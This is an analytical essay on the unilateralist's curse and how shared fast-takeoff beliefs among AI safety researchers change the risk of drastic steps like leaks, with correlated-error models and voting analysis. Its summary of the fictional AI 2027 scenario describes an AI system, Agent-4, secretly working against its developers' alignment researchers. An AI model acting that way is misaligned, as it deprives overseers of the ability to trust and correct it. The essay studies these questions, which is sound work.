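# Shared Fast-Takeoff Beliefs in the AI Safety Community and the Unilateralist's Curse

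## What is the unilateralist's curse, and what does it assume about error?

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone that affects everyone. Each judges the step as well as they can, but some will judge it too favourably. The step goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic actor takes it, so harmful steps happen more often than they would if a single person decided. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, named the problem and gave a simple mathematical model of it. A revised version appeared as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016).

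The problem is relevant to the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers, writers and funders who work on preventing disasters from advanced AI. Some of its members expect AI to improve very quickly once it reaches roughly human ability, and may therefore see good reason to take an extreme step. In the standard model of the curse, each person errs independently. But people who have read the same essays and debated the same arguments may all make the same mistake.

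The fictional scenario *AI 2027* includes such a case. OpenBrain, a leading American laboratory, relies on an AI system, Agent-4, for much of its research. In September 2027 the company's alignment researchers, whose job is to make AI systems pursue the aims their builders intend, find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. They circulate an internal memo and press the company to stop using the system until they understand what is going on. The leadership hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. A public backlash follows, Congress issues subpoenas, and other countries demand a pause.

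Anyone who had read the memo could have leaked it. The scenario has about ten human alignment researchers with access to the project, and the worried ones argue that years of progress are happening in weeks. If nine of the ten thought a leak would do more harm than good and the tenth disagreed, the memo would still reach the newspaper. The suspicion about Agent-4 turns out to be correct in the story, so the problem can arise even without a false alarm. People who accept the alarm can still disagree about whether a leak would help. In one of the scenario's endings, a joint committee of government and company representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 anyway.

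### Takeoff, timelines and priors

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, or happens as a sudden jump. Bostrom's categories, summarised in *Superintelligence 6*, are stricter: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses an economic measure and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A "slow" takeoff by that definition could still transform the world within a few years, which Bostrom would class as moderate. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes how quickly AI's capabilities improve from how quickly its effects on the world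 appear, and a person can expect rapid improvement but delayed effects.

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI arrives, which is different from takeoff speed. One person may expect human-level AI in 2028 and gradual improvement in capabilities afterwards, while another expects it in 2050 and a jump in capabilities within weeks. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* warns that the usual vocabulary will lead policymakers to confuse timelines with takeoff speed.

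The fast-takeoff prior is the probability a person gives to a fast takeoff before weighing the evidence in a particular case, such as whether to leak a certain memo. This prior can settle the decision by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a leak does two units of good if takeoff is fast, because outsiders would otherwise learn of the danger too late, and one unit of harm if it is slow, because ordinary oversight would have coped. The leak then has positive expected value for anyone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff above one in three. Two researchers who agree on everything in the memo will reach opposite decisions if one starts at 25% and the other at 50%.

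A drastic step is an action with large, hard-to-reverse effects on others that one person or organisation can take alone. One example is leaking confidential documents. Another is sabotage, which states as well as individuals may attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a regime of deterrence in which rivals respond to a state's bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. Someone who distrusts the existing laboratories may found a new one, which adds a competitor to the race. The most extreme proposal is the "pivotal act", in which whoever first controls a sufficiently powerful AI uses it to stop all other such projects by force. Beliefs about takeoff matter here because *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that a fairly slow takeoff would make such an act difficult, "risky or bloody". In April 2026 authorities alleged that a 20-year-old man had thrown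 a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported from court documents that he had written of "our impending extinction", a fear that a person can hold without any view on how fast takeoff would go.

### The model

Bostrom and colleagues consider N actors, each of whom can carry out the same initiative. Nobody knows the initiative's true value to the common good, V*, which may be positive or negative. Each actor forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error d, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and have cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

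Suppose the initiative is harmful, with V* below zero. An actor wrongly goes ahead only if their error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means an error larger than −V*. The probability that one particular actor holds back is F(−V*). For the initiative not to happen, all N actors must hold back, and because their errors are independent the probabilities multiply:

P(at least one acts wrongly) = 1 − F(−V*)^N

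Multiplying the actors' separate chances of holding back gives the chance that they all hold back only if their errors are independent, meaning that one actor's error carries no information about another's.

In the standard worked example, the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V* = −1, so the harm equals one standard deviation of error. F(1) is about 0.841, so a lone actor wrongly goes ahead 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 49.9% with four actors, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as passing 50%, and 57.8% with five. The table repeats the calculation for milder and more severe harms.

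| Number of actors | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |

If the ten researchers in *AI 2027* met these assumptions and a leak had a true value of −1, the memo would get out about four times in five, even though each researcher would choose correctly 84% of the time. Adding more actors raises the risk. In a note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the probability that someone acts approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors are limited in size and the harm is so great that no error within that limit could make the action look beneficial.

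Errors in judgment rarely prevent a beneficial initiative. With five actors and V* = +1, the initiative fails to go ahead only if all five underestimate its value badly enough to reject it, which has a probability of about one in 10,000. If four people hold back, the fifth can still act, whether the step is good or bad.

The idea comes from the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders who each estimate the worth of an oil field may be right on average, but the bidder with the highest estimate wins and so tends to overpay. In the unilateralist's version, the actors want what is good for everyone, and the "winner" is whoever thinks best of the initiative. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. Austin thought that a few could do little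 harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

This result holds even when, as in the model, everyone cares about the common good and is as likely to underestimate the value of a step as to overestimate it. Actors take the step too often because one favourable estimate is enough for it to go ahead, however many others are unfavourable. The result also holds for reversible steps, although the damage is greater when nobody can undo it. The same reasoning applies in reverse when any one actor can spoil something that needs everybody, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. An agreement among AI laboratories to pause would have this form if a single defector could wreck it.

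### The highest estimate and the jury theorem

The result seems at odds with the familiar finding that groups often judge better than individuals. The classic statement of that finding is the 1785 jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. In its basic form, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a group chooses between two options, such as guilty and not guilty, by majority vote. The theorem assumes that each voter is more likely than not to be right and that the voters judge independently. Another paper with the same title, *Jury theorems*, distinguishes two conclusions that such results usually support: larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, and the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows.

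Bostrom and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of the group's average estimate and call the curse its obverse. As a group grows, independent errors cancel and the average estimate gets close to the true value. The highest estimate moves further from the true value, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a large positive error. Among five actors with standard normal errors, the largest error is about 1.16 on average, so when V* = −1, the most optimistic actor tends to estimate a value slightly above zero.

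The chance that an initiative goes ahead depends heavily on how the group turns its estimates into a decision. With the same five actors, the same evidence, and V* = −1, the initiative goes ahead 57.8% of the time if any one of them can launch it, 15.9% if one designated actor decides alone, 3.1% under majority vote, and 1.3% if the group acts on the average of the five estimates. The last two figures are so low because the five errors are independent and tend to offset one another.

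### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy called the principle of conformity. Someone who could take or spoil a step alone, and who is acting for the common good, should become less willing to do so, to the point where the excess of action would disappear if everyone did the same. Their paper describes three ways to achieve this. The actors can share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. Each actor can re-estimate the step's value on the assumption that theirs is the most favourable view in the group, which in practice means setting a higher threshold for action. Or, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", they can keep their beliefs but leave the choice to a vote, an existing law or an agreed person.

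Deliberation is the natural place to start, but it has limits, especially for leaks. If people are deciding whether to release dangerous information, consulting widely may itself release it. People who could take the same action may also not know of each other, and even full discussion does not guarantee agreement.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history seems to count against the principle, since much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They suggest that successful defiance may simply be easier to remember than failed defiance, and that in deferential societies the curse may have offset an opposite tendency to do too little. In a further reply that the journal version omits, the working paper suggests that perhaps unilateral action was unwise and the world was lucky. It argues that luck could hold over so many cases if the outcomes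 were correlated, because many separate gambles on science would then amount to one large gamble. That argument concerns how the initiatives turned out, but the same reasoning extends to how people judge them. To the extent that ten researchers all rely on one argument about takeoff, they will be right or wrong together.

### What the authors say about dependence

Bostrom and colleagues assume from the outset that errors are independent, and they return to this assumption only briefly. Their most direct remark is that they expect majority voting to reduce systematic bias in the group so long as individual biases are "at least partially independent of one another". If every voter overrates a step for the same reason, most votes will contain the same mistake, and voting will not remove it. Letting one arbitrary member decide still eliminates the excess action that comes from having many possible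 actors, even if the members share a bias. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that this does not correct that member's own errors.

In a note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues consider errors that lean upwards in general, for instance through optimism. Such a bias may lead even a lone actor to take a very harmful step, but they call this "unrelated to the curse". In the worked example, if everyone overrated the step by one unit, the typical estimate would rise from −1 to zero, and a single actor would err half the time instead of 15.9% of the time. The remark is right by definition, because the curse is the extra risk from adding actors and a common bias is dangerous with only one. Someone deciding whether to act still faces both problems. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the opposite case, in which everyone is too pessimistic and the curse helpfully offsets the bias, though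 they suspect it is rare. A mistaken belief in fast takeoff could bias judgments in either direction, since it may make a leak look urgent and a new laboratory look reckless.

The calculation for correcting one's own estimate assumes that actors share the same prior, receive independent evidence and know that the others are using the same strategy. In a second note, Bostrom and colleagues observe that in real cases the others are likely to have different priors and "non-independent information", and that the number of others may be unknown. They say their equation can accommodate this, but it would require a far more complex model, which they do not build.

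In the remaining note, Bostrom and colleagues cite a 1992 paper by Krishna Ladha on the jury theorem and correlated votes for the point that "a certain level of voting correlation" does not make majority voting perform worse. A group's vote can therefore be useful even if its members are not strangers. Bostrom and colleagues do not say what that level is, or how someone inside a close-knit community could tell whether its members had exceeded it.

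## Do shared errors make rash action more likely?

Suppose that leaking a laboratory's internal safety memo is worth +10 to the world if a fast takeoff is imminent and −4 if it is not. The units are arbitrary. For someone who gives an imminent fast takeoff probability p, the expected value of the leak is

10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4

This equals zero when p is 4/14, or about 29%. The leak has a value of −1.2 when p is 20%, so a well-meaning person doesn't leak the memo, but at 35% the value is +0.9 and the same person sends it to a newspaper.

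If five researchers put the probability at 14%, 17%, 20%, 23% and 26%, each decides against leaking. If one of them mistakenly adds 15 points, that person passes the break-even point and leaks the memo, even though the group would have voted four to one against it. If all five read the same persuasive essay and each adds 15 points, their estimates run from 29% to 41%, and all five would vote to leak, although nobody has learned anything new about the memo.

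The essay may be right. If the true probability is 35%, all five were making the same mistake before they read it, and the essay corrected them. A shared belief also matters less for decisions far from break-even. If the leak's harm without a fast takeoff were 40 units instead of 4, the break-even point would be 80%, and a 15-point shift would change none of the five decisions.

### A model with shared error

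The independent model of Bostrom and colleagues has no place for such an essay, but a small change makes room for it. Each actor's error becomes

error = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

Both parts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared part has one value for the whole group, and each actor's own part is drawn separately. The error correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance that comes from the shared part. The square roots keep each actor's total variance at ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1, so every actor is as accurate as before, whatever the value of ρ.

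As in the earlier worked example, let the step have a true value V* of −1, so that an actor wrongly goes ahead when their error exceeds 1. Once the shared part has a particular value s, only the own parts vary, and the probabilities multiply as they did in the independent model. With five actors,

P(at least one acts wrongly, given s) = 1 − Φ((1 − √ρ × s) / √(1 − ρ))^5

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Averaging over all values of s gives the overall probability. At ρ = 0.5, the result varies greatly with s. If the shared part is zero, at least one of the five acts wrongly 34% of the time. If it is +1, the figure is 87%, and if it is −1, only 4%.

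The table gives the overall results.

| Five actors, V* = −1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular actor is wrong | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| At least one acts wrongly | 57.8% | 41.4% | 15.9% |
| A majority is wrong | 3.1% | 10.6% | 15.9% |
| The average of the five estimates is wrong | 1.3% | 9.8% | 15.9% |
| All five are wrong | 0.01% | 1.5% | 15.9% |

Shared error weakens the unilateralist's curse. With five independent actors, there are five separate chances that someone will badly overrate a harmful step. When their errors are correlated, there are fewer separate chances, and when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), there is only one. For the ten alignment researchers in *AI 2027*, the chance of at least one wrongful leak falls from 82.2% with independent errors to 53.9% at ρ = 0.5.

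The same correlation removes most of the benefit of consulting the group. With independent errors, requiring a majority vote instead of letting any actor proceed alone cuts the risk from 57.8% to 3.1%, a factor of almost 19. At ρ = 0.5 the vote cuts it from 41.4% to 10.6%, a factor of about four. At ρ = 1 the vote does not reduce the risk, because all five actors make the same judgment. Acting on the average of their estimates does slightly better than voting at ρ = 0.5, but its benefit also shrinks as the correlation rises.

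Shared errors also make it more likely that nobody takes a good step. By symmetry, the last row of the table is also the chance that all five actors reject a step with V* = +1, which rises from almost zero with independent errors to 15.9% at ρ = 1.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives a simpler example of the two effects. Each of two beliefs is wrong 20% of the time. If one wrong belief is enough to cause a loss, a loss occurs 36% of the time when errors are independent and 20% when they are fully shared. If both beliefs must be wrong, the figures are 4% and 20%. An observer who knew only that each belief was 80% accurate could not tell these cases apart. A leak that any one person can make resembles the case where one wrong belief is enough, and an action that requires two signatures resembles the case where both must be wrong.

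Beaumaster and Schrater also prove a general version, which compares errors that tend to occur together with independent errors of the same frequency. Sharing errors helps when an additional mistake does less damage the more mistakes have already happened, and hurts when it does more.

### Voting rules and very large groups

A larger electorate does not solve the problem. In a very large group the own parts of the errors cancel, and the median member's error is simply √ρ × s. A majority therefore wrongly approves a harmful step whenever √ρ × s is greater than |V*|, which means whenever s exceeds |V*|/√ρ. Since s is a standard normal variable, the probability is

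P(a very large majority is wrong) = Φ(−|V*| / √ρ)

With V* = −1 and ρ = 0.5, the chance that a majority wrongly approves the step approaches 7.9% as the number of voters grows. A single actor errs 15.9% of the time, so a vote among thousands of people would only halve the risk. For the same V*, the limit is 0.08% at ρ = 0.1, 2.3% at ρ = 0.25 and 13.2% at ρ = 0.8. For a worse step, with V* = −2 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 0.2%, because the shared error must be much larger before most people approve.

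Li and Hai (2026) treat the problem more generally in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. In their model, n members vote on whether to accept a proposal that is either good or bad, and each member is more likely to approve a good one. As above, each member's error has a shared part and an individual part, but here the correlation between errors may differ between good and bad proposals. The group accepts the proposal if at least k members approve, so k = 1 is unilateral action, k = n is unanimity, and majority rule lies in between.

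Li and Hai prove that when one approval is enough, the group accepts proposals less often as correlation rises. They present this as a loss, because a rule this permissive is meant to rescue good proposals that most members would reject. But the proof also covers bad proposals, which the group should accept less often. When approval must be unanimous, bad proposals pass more often if members make the same mistakes. Under majority rule with an odd number of members, a little correlation makes the group more likely both to accept bad proposals and to reject good ones, at least when members are right more often than not. Li and Hai also checked higher correlations numerically, over 2,700 combinations of the other parameters, and found no case in which more correlation reduced the majority's losses.

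Their result for very large majorities is the limit derived above, written in terms of each member's accuracy. They add that as the correlation approaches 1, every voting rule for a committee of fixed size gives the same result as asking one member.

When one approval is enough, the probability that someone approves approaches certainty as the committee grows, as long as the correlation between members' errors is below 1. Correlation makes the unilateralist's curse grow more slowly with size, but a large enough community will almost certainly still include someone whose own error leads them to approve.

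The more harmful a wrongful acceptance is compared with a missed opportunity, the more approvals a group should require. For a drastic step with severe and irreversible harms, this favours requiring more than a bare majority. However, Li and Hai show that more approvals can sometimes be weaker evidence. In their example, each of nine committee members approves 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones, and their errors are more strongly correlated on the bad ones. Nine approvals are then weaker evidence for a proposal than eight, because complete agreement is more typical of a shared mistake.

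A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised a related worry about majority votes. If most of a population follows one guru, a majority vote mostly reflects his opinion, so anything he favours counts as "multilateral" and anything he opposes counts as "unilateral". This is true even if everyone else follows many different gurus who all think he is wrong.

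### Correlation and added bias

The finding that shared error weakens the curse depends on holding each actor's accuracy fixed. In the table above, each actor's own error therefore shrinks as the shared error grows. This would happen if members replaced some of their own mistakes with shared ones, for instance by adopting the community's standard estimate instead of making their own. But a community may also acquire a shared error while its members' own errors stay just as large. The next table shows this case, with a shared error added to own errors that keep a standard deviation of 1.

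| Five actors, V* = −1 | One particular actor is wrong | At least one acts wrongly | A majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own errors only | 15.9% | 57.8% | 3.1% |
| Plus a shared error of +1 | 50.0% | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Plus a shared error of −1 | 2.3% | 10.9% | 0.01% |
| Plus a shared error of unknown direction (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 24.0% | 55.1% | 18.9% |

If everyone overrates the step by one unit, a harmful leak is almost certain and a vote is no better than a coin toss. Both the curse and the vote become much less dangerous if everyone underrates it by one unit. When the direction of the shared error is unknown, the chance that at least one person acts falls only slightly, from 57.8% to 55.1%, because the cases in which the group is too cautious offset those in which it is too eager. But the majority is wrong six times as often as before.

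Correlation and bias therefore describe the same thing at different times. Before anyone knows which way a community's common beliefs err, the right model includes a shared error that may be positive or negative. In any actual decision, that error has a definite value, and the group behaves as though it had a bias of that size. For example, a fast-takeoff prior that is too high may lead members to overestimate the value of a leak and underestimate the value of founding a new laboratory.

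A higher threshold for acting, one of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose, does not address shared errors. In their calculation, V*, the action's true value, comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the estimates have independent errors of the same variance. The best threshold is then 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. If the four actors instead had identical errors, the best threshold would return to zero, as for a lone actor, because nobody could be more optimistic than the rest. A higher threshold could still offset a positive shared error by luck, but the group cannot tell from its spread of opinion how large that error is.

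Another LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that fully rational actors would largely escape the curse without talking to one another. A researcher deciding whether to publish a risky paper can reason that the choice matters only if everyone else holds back, and that their restraint is evidence against publishing. Suppose that five researchers each receive an independent signal that is right 75% of the time, that good and bad papers are equally common, and that the other four act on their own signals. If the fifth researcher's signal is favourable and the other four are unfavourable, the chance that publication is good is 3.6%. But if the other four all relied on a single source that is also right 75% of the time, their restraint counts as only one unfavourable signal. The chance is then 50%, so the fifth researcher has far less reason to hold back.

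The post also recommends a majority vote as a faster way to reduce mistakes, relying on Condorcet's jury theorem. A commenter objected that the analysis "all goes out the window" if the noise in the researchers' private information is not independent.

### Why rash steps come in clusters

With five actors who each err 15.9% of the time, the average number of wrongful actions is 0.79 at every value of ρ. As ρ rises, incidents become rarer but involve more actors on average. When at least one actor goes ahead wrongly, the average number who do so is 1.4 with independent errors, 1.9 at ρ = 0.5 and 5 at ρ = 1.

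This clustering does no extra harm if the first action does all the damage, as when one person leaks the memo to a newspaper and later leaks add nothing. Other drastic steps make one another worse, as when several new laboratories join a race or several acts of sabotage provoke retaliation. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm grows with the square of the number of people who act. The average harm is then 1.3 units with independent errors, 2.0 at ρ = 0.5 and 4.0 at ρ = 1. For steps of this kind, shared errors increase the average harm even though they reduce the chance that anyone acts.

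Shared beliefs also make people act closer together in time. The five researchers in the example all start below the break-even point of 29%. If a striking new AI model leads them all to add 15 points to their probability of fast takeoff in the same week, they will all favour the leak at once. The same change in belief may push other people past their break-even points for different steps, because those calculations also depend on the probability of fast takeoff. Independent errors would occur at different times, so people could see the result of one rash step before anyone took another.

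Stickler, Ott and colleagues (2023) mathematically modeled the timing of decisions within a group in *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers*. Each member gathers evidence one observation at a time and decides between two hypotheses once the evidence for either is strong enough. At each step, all members see the same observation with probability c; otherwise, each sees a separate one. Members do not know which observations are shared and cannot see whether anyone else has decided. As c rises, they decide closer together in time.

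The first person to decide is also less accurate than someone deciding alone, even though everyone uses the same standard of evidence and is equally confident on reaching it. Deciding well before everyone else is a sign that the shared evidence may be misleading. If the shared evidence points the wrong way, other people's private evidence tends to point the right way and keeps them undecided. If it points the right way, private evidence usually agrees with it, and several people decide at about the same time.

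The effect disappears when the evidence is entirely private or entirely common, and is greatest when about half is common. By the formula Stickler and colleagues derive for a simple two-person case, a lone observer is right 88.1% of the time, while the first of the two to decide is right 86.2% of the time if half the observations are common. The loss grows with group size, and in the larger simulations early deciders were less accurate than late ones by as much as 20%. Taking a majority vote among the first few to decide helped only modestly.

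In Stickler and colleagues' model, the first person to decide may settle on either hypothesis. The unilateralist's situation differs in one respect, because a person who decides against acting leaves the others free to go ahead. The model's result still matters for someone who reaches a drastic conclusion before equally well-informed colleagues do. That person will feel no less certain than the colleagues who decide later, but is more likely to be wrong.

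### How strongly do real judges err together?

Li and Hai measured the correlation between the errors of language models, which researchers can test on thousands of questions with known answers. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was correct, whether a computer program worked and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. Among openly available models from different families, the average error correlation was about 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. The middle 90% of estimates for pairs of models ran from 0.24 to 0.85. If each judge were right 80% of the time, correlations in that range would leave between 21% and 90% of a single judge's error in place, however many judges voted. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00.

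These correlations are between the underlying scores in the model, and the corresponding correlations between final verdicts are smaller. In the five-actor example, ρ = 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.28 between two actors' errors. When one actor misjudges the step, the chance that a particular colleague does the same rises from 16% to 39%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the final verdicts of three models that judged how prediction markets should resolve. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, the Llama model was also wrong 77% of the time.

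All these figures describe language models, not people. Models from different companies may have learned from much the same text, and they answered short questions with definite answers. There is no answer key for whether to leak a memo, either for the person deciding or for anyone who wants to measure how often such judgments are wrong together. Li and Hai also had to leave out pairs in which one model approved or rejected nearly everything, because their votes gave no usable estimate.

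In their test of different voting rules, most of the improvement over majority voting came from accounting for the severity of each kind of error, and less came from accounting for correlation. Majority voting produced an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the number of required approvals to suit the severity of each kind of error reduced the loss to 52.50, even on the false assumption that the models erred independently. Allowing for correlation reduced it further, to 50.77.

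Beaumaster and Schrater analysed human forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, covering 6,608 forecasters and 497 questions whose outcomes are known. Three forecasters on the same question were all wrong 2.7 times as often as independent forecasters of the same accuracy would have been. Even among the most accurate tenth of forecasters, trios were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent.

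Part of this excess arises because some questions are hard for everyone, so it does not by itself point to common sources. Beaumaster and Schrater therefore compared groups of forecasters after adjusting for question difficulty and each person's accuracy. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. But pairs of teammates, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, and threes were wrong together 1.21 times as often. Teams may not have been assigned at random, so teammates may already have thought alike. Still, the pattern suggests that seeing the same forecasts matters more than learning the same method.

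### When correlation does little harm

Bostrom and colleagues cite a 1992 result by Krishna Ladha, which Pivato (2016) describes more exactly in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*. Ladha showed that as a group grows, its majority still becomes almost certain to be right if the average correlation between members is small enough. Pivato extends the result to many other voting rules, provided the average correlation shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

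Whether a community meets this condition depends on how its members come to share errors. Suppose that people form separate discussion groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups. The average correlation over all pairs is about 0.05 in a community of 100 people and 0.005 in a community of 1,000. Voting in the larger community works very well, even though everyone has close associates who tend to make the same mistakes. If instead all 1,000 people rely on the same essay, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5 as a result, adding members does not help and the limit of 7.9% applies.

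Pivato finds that a social network satisfies the condition as long as it is not too densely connected, and that the condition still holds after discussion as long as no individual has too much influence. How opinions spread also matters. In work from the 1990s that Pivato summarises, Ladha and the statistician Sven Berg modelled contagion between voters. In one version large majorities still became almost certain to be right, while in another they did not, although the group remained more reliable than an individual.

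A single correlation figure describes how pairs of people err together but not how larger groups do, so it does not fully settle whether shared errors make rash action more likely. Kaniovski (2008) found a family of cases in which correlation has no effect on how often a jury is right. He also found cases in which enlarging a jury with positively correlated votes makes it less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate after that. The table for five actors assumes that a single common influence affects everyone equally. That assumption suits a community with one dominant set of arguments better than one with several rival schools.

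Small values of ρ do little damage to voting. Even at ρ = 0.2, a majority vote in a very large group wrongly approves the step with V* = −1 only 1.3% of the time. The damage is serious when all voters draw on a small set of unreliable sources, a case that Franz Dietrich and Christian List analysed in 2004. According to Pivato's summary of their work, even an enormous electorate can then be no more reliable than those sources.

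## What is agreement within one community worth as evidence?

Suppose twenty AI safety researchers study the prospects for a fast takeoff and all conclude that it is likely. Their agreement would be strong evidence if they judged independently, but it might be worth little more than one researcher's opinion if they all relied on the same few arguments. The effective number of judges, a measure of this difference, is the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as the correlated group's average.

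### The effective number of judges

In the model of shared error, averaging the estimates of N judges reduces only their own errors, so the variance of the average's error is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

For n independent judges, the variance would be 1/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

effective number of judges = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.6, twenty judges count as 20/12.4, or about 1.6, independent judges. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so a group with this correlation never counts as more than 1.7, however large it is.

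| Number of judges | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

At ρ = 0.6, the second judge adds 0.25 to the effective number and the next eighteen together add 0.36. Another thousand would add about 0.05. An equally accurate judge whose errors were independent of the group's would add 1, if the combined estimate gave that judge enough weight.

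The result goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), in which Clemen and Winkler studied sources with related errors, mainly normally distributed ones. They found that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on the set's precision tend to be "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines how much an additional expert contributes when their views are correlated with those of the existing experts.

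The simple formula assumes that all judges are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It also requires the correlation between their errors, not how often they agree. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, a philosophical account of when additional opinions count, points out that two people who are each right five times out of six will agree at least two-thirds of the time. They may agree because both are good at the task. Researchers cannot yet measure error correlation (ρ) for forecasts of takeoff speed, but if it lies between 0.3 and 0.6, twenty judges count as between 1.6 and 3 independent ones.

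### Why the spread of opinion is misleading

The spread of opinion in a group reflects only the judges' own errors. Every estimate contains the shared error, so it cancels when we subtract one estimate from another. In the model, the variance within the group is about 1 − ρ, however far the group as a whole is from the truth. People often use this spread to judge the group's uncertainty, which leaves out the shared error.

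With twenty judges and ρ = 0.6, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.63. An observer who treated them as independent would divide by the square root of 20 and conclude that the average has a typical error of 0.14. Its true typical error is 0.79, more than five times as large. A 95% confidence interval based on the smaller figure would contain the true value only a little over a quarter of the time.

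Discussion can make the spread even more misleading. If each of the twenty hears the group's average and moves their estimate halfway towards it, the standard deviation falls from 0.63 to 0.32, but the average doesn't change and so is no more accurate.

A good record on other questions does not rule out a shared error either. Suppose every member of the group is well calibrated, so that each member's 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time over many unrelated topics. At ρ = 0.6, about 99% of the members' intervals contain the truth on a topic where the shared error happens to be zero. On a topic where the shared error is two standard deviations from zero, only 56% do, and nearly all the others miss in the same direction.

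The same problem arises when many forecasts depend on one assumption. If fifty predictions about AI all assume that computing will keep improving at its present rate, and all fifty come true, they may count as only one successful test of that assumption.

### Do numbers count when beliefs share a source?

Philosophers have debated the same problem without assuming that errors follow any particular distribution. Alvin Goldman used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to criticise the idea that a novice should simply side with the larger group when experts disagree.

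Suppose that Ruth believes that takeoff will be fast, and Omar then agrees with her. The additional evidence from Omar's agreement depends on the ratio

P(Omar agrees | Ruth believes it and it is true) / P(Omar agrees | Ruth believes it and it is false)

If Omar accepts everything Ruth believes, he is certain to agree with her whether she is right or wrong. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so his agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if he agrees 80% of the time in either case. His agreement is further evidence only if he is more likely to agree with Ruth when she is right than when she is wrong.

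*When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that deciding whom to believe by counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions holds in general. It objects that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, challenged the principle in a 2013 essay. The introduction to the book containing it (Christensen and Lackey, 2013) describes her target as the assumption that several equally qualified people who disagree with someone count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent. Barnett explains her argument using the example of a student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam. If the copier first checks the answer for mistakes, or at least considers whether the classmate is good at logic, the copier's agreement gives an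 outsider some further reason to trust the answer. A copier who does neither adds no such reason, but Lackey attributes this to the copier's irrationality, which means that the two students were never equally qualified.

Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by how it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time. One person uses its head movements instead, which are equally reliable, and nobody ever misapplies either method. If the millions say a chicken is male and the one person says it is female, an onlooker should consider both answers equally likely. Each of the millions may have discovered the method alone, but their opinions still count as one, because anyone who knew the method and one person's verdict could have predicted the rest.

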